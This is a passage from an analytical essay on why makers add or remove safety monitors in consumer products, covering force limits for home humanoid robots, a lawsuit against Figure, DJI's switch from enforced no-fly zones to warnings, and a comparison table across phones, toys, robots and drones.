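F is the highest permitted force and k is the stiffness of the body part. The combined mass μ is 1 ÷ (1/m₁ + 1/m₂), where m₁ is the moving mass of the robot and m₂ is the mass of the body part. For a brief blow to an adult's chest, the specification uses F = 280 newtons, k = 25,000 newtons per metre and m₂ = 40 kilograms. An arm with a moving mass of 10 kilograms has a μ of 8 kilograms and must stay below about 0.63 metres per second. An arm with a moving mass of 2 kilograms could move at 1.28 metres per second.

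A small safety controller can enforce this by reading the speed of each joint and cutting the motors' power if the arm moves too fast. The arithmetic is trivial, but it is expensive to add and test a second controller that keeps working when the main computer fails. The formula also shows that a maker can make the robot safer by using a lighter arm instead of a faster monitor. But the limits are based on adult workers, and a toddler's head may be level with the robot's hand.

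Cutting the power is a poor way to make a two-legged robot safe, because the robot falls over. If a 30-kilogram robot collapses and its centre of mass drops 0.7 metres, the fall releases about 200 joules. The chest limit corresponds to about 1.6 joules. Only part of the fall's energy would reach a person underneath, but the total is more than a hundred times the limit. The robot therefore has to stay balanced while it stops, so its balancing software has to work during the emergency. That software is far more complicated than a relay that cuts the power, and it may run on the computer that has just failed.

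Standards do not yet fully address this. ISO 13482, first published in 2014, covers robots that help people in daily life, but it was written mainly for wheeled and wearable machines. In 2025, ISO was still drafting ISO 25785-1, a workplace standard for robots that must balance actively. The EU's machinery rules exclude many household appliances, so their requirement for obstacle detection may not apply to every home robot. In the United States, no agency approves a home robot's safety controller before sale.

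The best-known allegation of a weakened safeguard is in a November 2025 lawsuit by Robert Gruendel, who had led product safety at the humanoid robot company Figure. He alleged that Figure had fired him for warning that its robots could fracture a human skull, and that it had shown investors a safety plan and then gutted it. Figure denied the allegations and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. Even if every allegation is true, the case concerns a company that was rushing rather than a processor with too little capacity to run a safety check.

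There is little other evidence. Few people own a humanoid robot, and no consumer group has published tests of these robots' safety controllers like PIRG's tests of toys. The absence of reported injuries mostly reflects the small number of robots in homes, so we can infer almost nothing from it about whether the monitors work.

### Drones

DJI, the largest maker of small drones, withdrew a safeguard from drones it had already sold. From 2013, its drones compared their GPS position with a map of airports, prisons and other sensitive sites. A drone would not enter a restricted area, though owners with verified accounts could unlock some zones themselves (Fortune, 2015). This geofence mostly restricted human pilots, but it applied equally when the drone was flying itself.

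In January 2024, DJI began replacing its own zones with official data in ten European countries (DJI, 2024). It did the same in the United States on 13 January 2025. DJI (2025) said that former no-fly zones would become "Enhanced Warning Zones", in which the app alerts the pilot but the drone keeps flying.

DJI removed the block on flying in certain zones, but its app still has to check the drone's location against those zones to show a warning. The change therefore can't have freed much computing power.

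DJI gave other reasons. Regulators hold the pilot responsible for where a drone flies, and none outside China had made geofencing compulsory in the decade since DJI introduced it. Pilots, including some who worked for emergency services, could immediately get official permission to fly near an airport, but then had to wait for someone at DJI to review their unlocking request by hand. DJI's zones also didn't always match the official ones.

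The complaint about maps has independent support. In October 2023, before DJI changed anything, the UK's aviation regulator, the CAA, warned drone users about errors in manufacturers' built-in geofencing in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems (RPAS) Geo-Awareness*. A geofence with a bad map blocks lawful flights and also lets pilots believe they can legally fly anywhere it allows.

Some people suspected a political motive because the US change came ten days after the government took a step towards banning DJI's drones. Moore's *DJI replaces geofences with advisories* reports both the suspicion and DJI's denial. The earlier rollout in Europe makes DJI's account more believable.

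DJI could have switched to official data without dropping the block, though. It could have loaded the new maps, automatically accepted official permissions and still stopped everyone else. That would have taken some engineering work and annoyed some customers. European rules require makers only to let users download and display the official zones. DJI had been doing more than that, and now does roughly what the law requires.

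China, DJI's home country, has stricter rules. Xinhua's *China publishes first mandatory national standard for civil drone industry* (2023) lists electronic fences among the mandatory requirements from 1 June 2024, the same year DJI was loosening its fence in Europe. As with immobilizers in Canada, the maker had the technology, and the law determined where it had to supply it.

It is much harder to tell whether anyone is less safe. A DJI drone hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles five days before the US change, while the fence was still in force, and Moore notes that the aircraft seems to have been outside the restricted zone anyway. DroneXL (2026) reports that the US Forest Service counted a record 218 drone incursions over wildfires in 2025, the first year without the block. But the count covers drones of every make and also depends on the number of fires and how many people bought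 drones.

DJI said there was "no evidence of increased risk" in Europe, but that means little unless someone looked for it. A researcher could do so, because DJI changed its geofencing in ten countries in January 2024, three more that June and the rest of the EU in January 2025. If geofencing had been preventing incursions near airports, they should have risen in the first ten countries before the others.

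US policy now relies on finding drone pilots after they break the rules. The FAA's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New Rule* describes a 2026 proposal under which pilots who enter restricted areas could lose their licences or face criminal charges. Police would find them through Remote ID, a signal that works like a number plate. This may deter careless pilots, but it is more like a log than a monitor because it doesn't stop the drone from reaching the airport.

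DJI's drones also sense obstacles in their path and return home when the battery runs low. DJI advertises these monitors, which protect the customer's drone, while customers complained about the geofence, which protected strangers.

### Which premises hold

The argument needs all four premises at once, and the four classes fail it in different places.

| Product and monitor | Uses something scarce? | Invisible to customers? | Maker pays only part of the harm? | Nothing binding? |
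|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone: filter on the built-in model | Yes, memory | Yes, except for false alarms | Yes, but a famous brand has more to lose | Mostly, though apps can't remove it |
| Phone: guardrail on an app's own model | Yes, memory and download size | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Toy: check on a server | No, except engineering money | Until it fails | Yes | Yes, outside California |
| Home robot: speed and force limits | Barely any computing, but some cost in parts | Mostly | Yes | Unclear for legged robots |
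| Drone: enforced no-fly zones | No | No, customers disliked them | Yes, strangers bear most of it | Yes in the US and Europe, no in China |

Only the app with its own model comes close to meeting all four premises. The third holds for all of these products, which suggests that who pays for the harm matters more here than how much computing power the monitor needs.

The size of the possible harm doesn't match the strength of the rules. A drone that hits an airliner could kill hundreds of people, and a falling robot could kill a child, while a bad text summary rarely injures anyone. Yet the phone's filter is the hardest of these safeguards for another company to leave out, because Apple and Google control the software it runs in.

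Price matters more for safety parts built into a device than for monitoring on servers. A $5 safety chip would be 17% of the price of a $29 toy, but 0.025% of the $20,000 that the company 1X asked for its home humanoid, NEO, in October 2025. An internet connection lets a small maker add a good monitor without changing the hardware, as FoloToy did, but it also lets a maker remove one, as DJI did.

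Many of these products never had a monitor that could be removed. A new toy company starts with another firm's chatbot and a deadline before Christmas. It has no earlier toy with a better monitor, and no safety engineer who would notice that one was missing. The same is true of an app maker who downloads an open model. Both are more likely never to fit a monitor than to remove one. This is probably also true of humanoid robot makers for now, since they can drop a safeguard from the plans before the first customer sees the robot.

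Monitors are more likely to be removed or weakened when an established maker added them voluntarily and customers then found them irritating. DJI's geofence meets these conditions, and Apple's filter could come to meet them.

Outsiders can discover that a toy has no monitor by buying the toy and talking to it. PIRG paid about $100 for each bear it tested this way. To check a humanoid robot's safety controller, outsiders would need a $20,000 robot, a force sensor and a way to make the main computer fail while the robot is moving.
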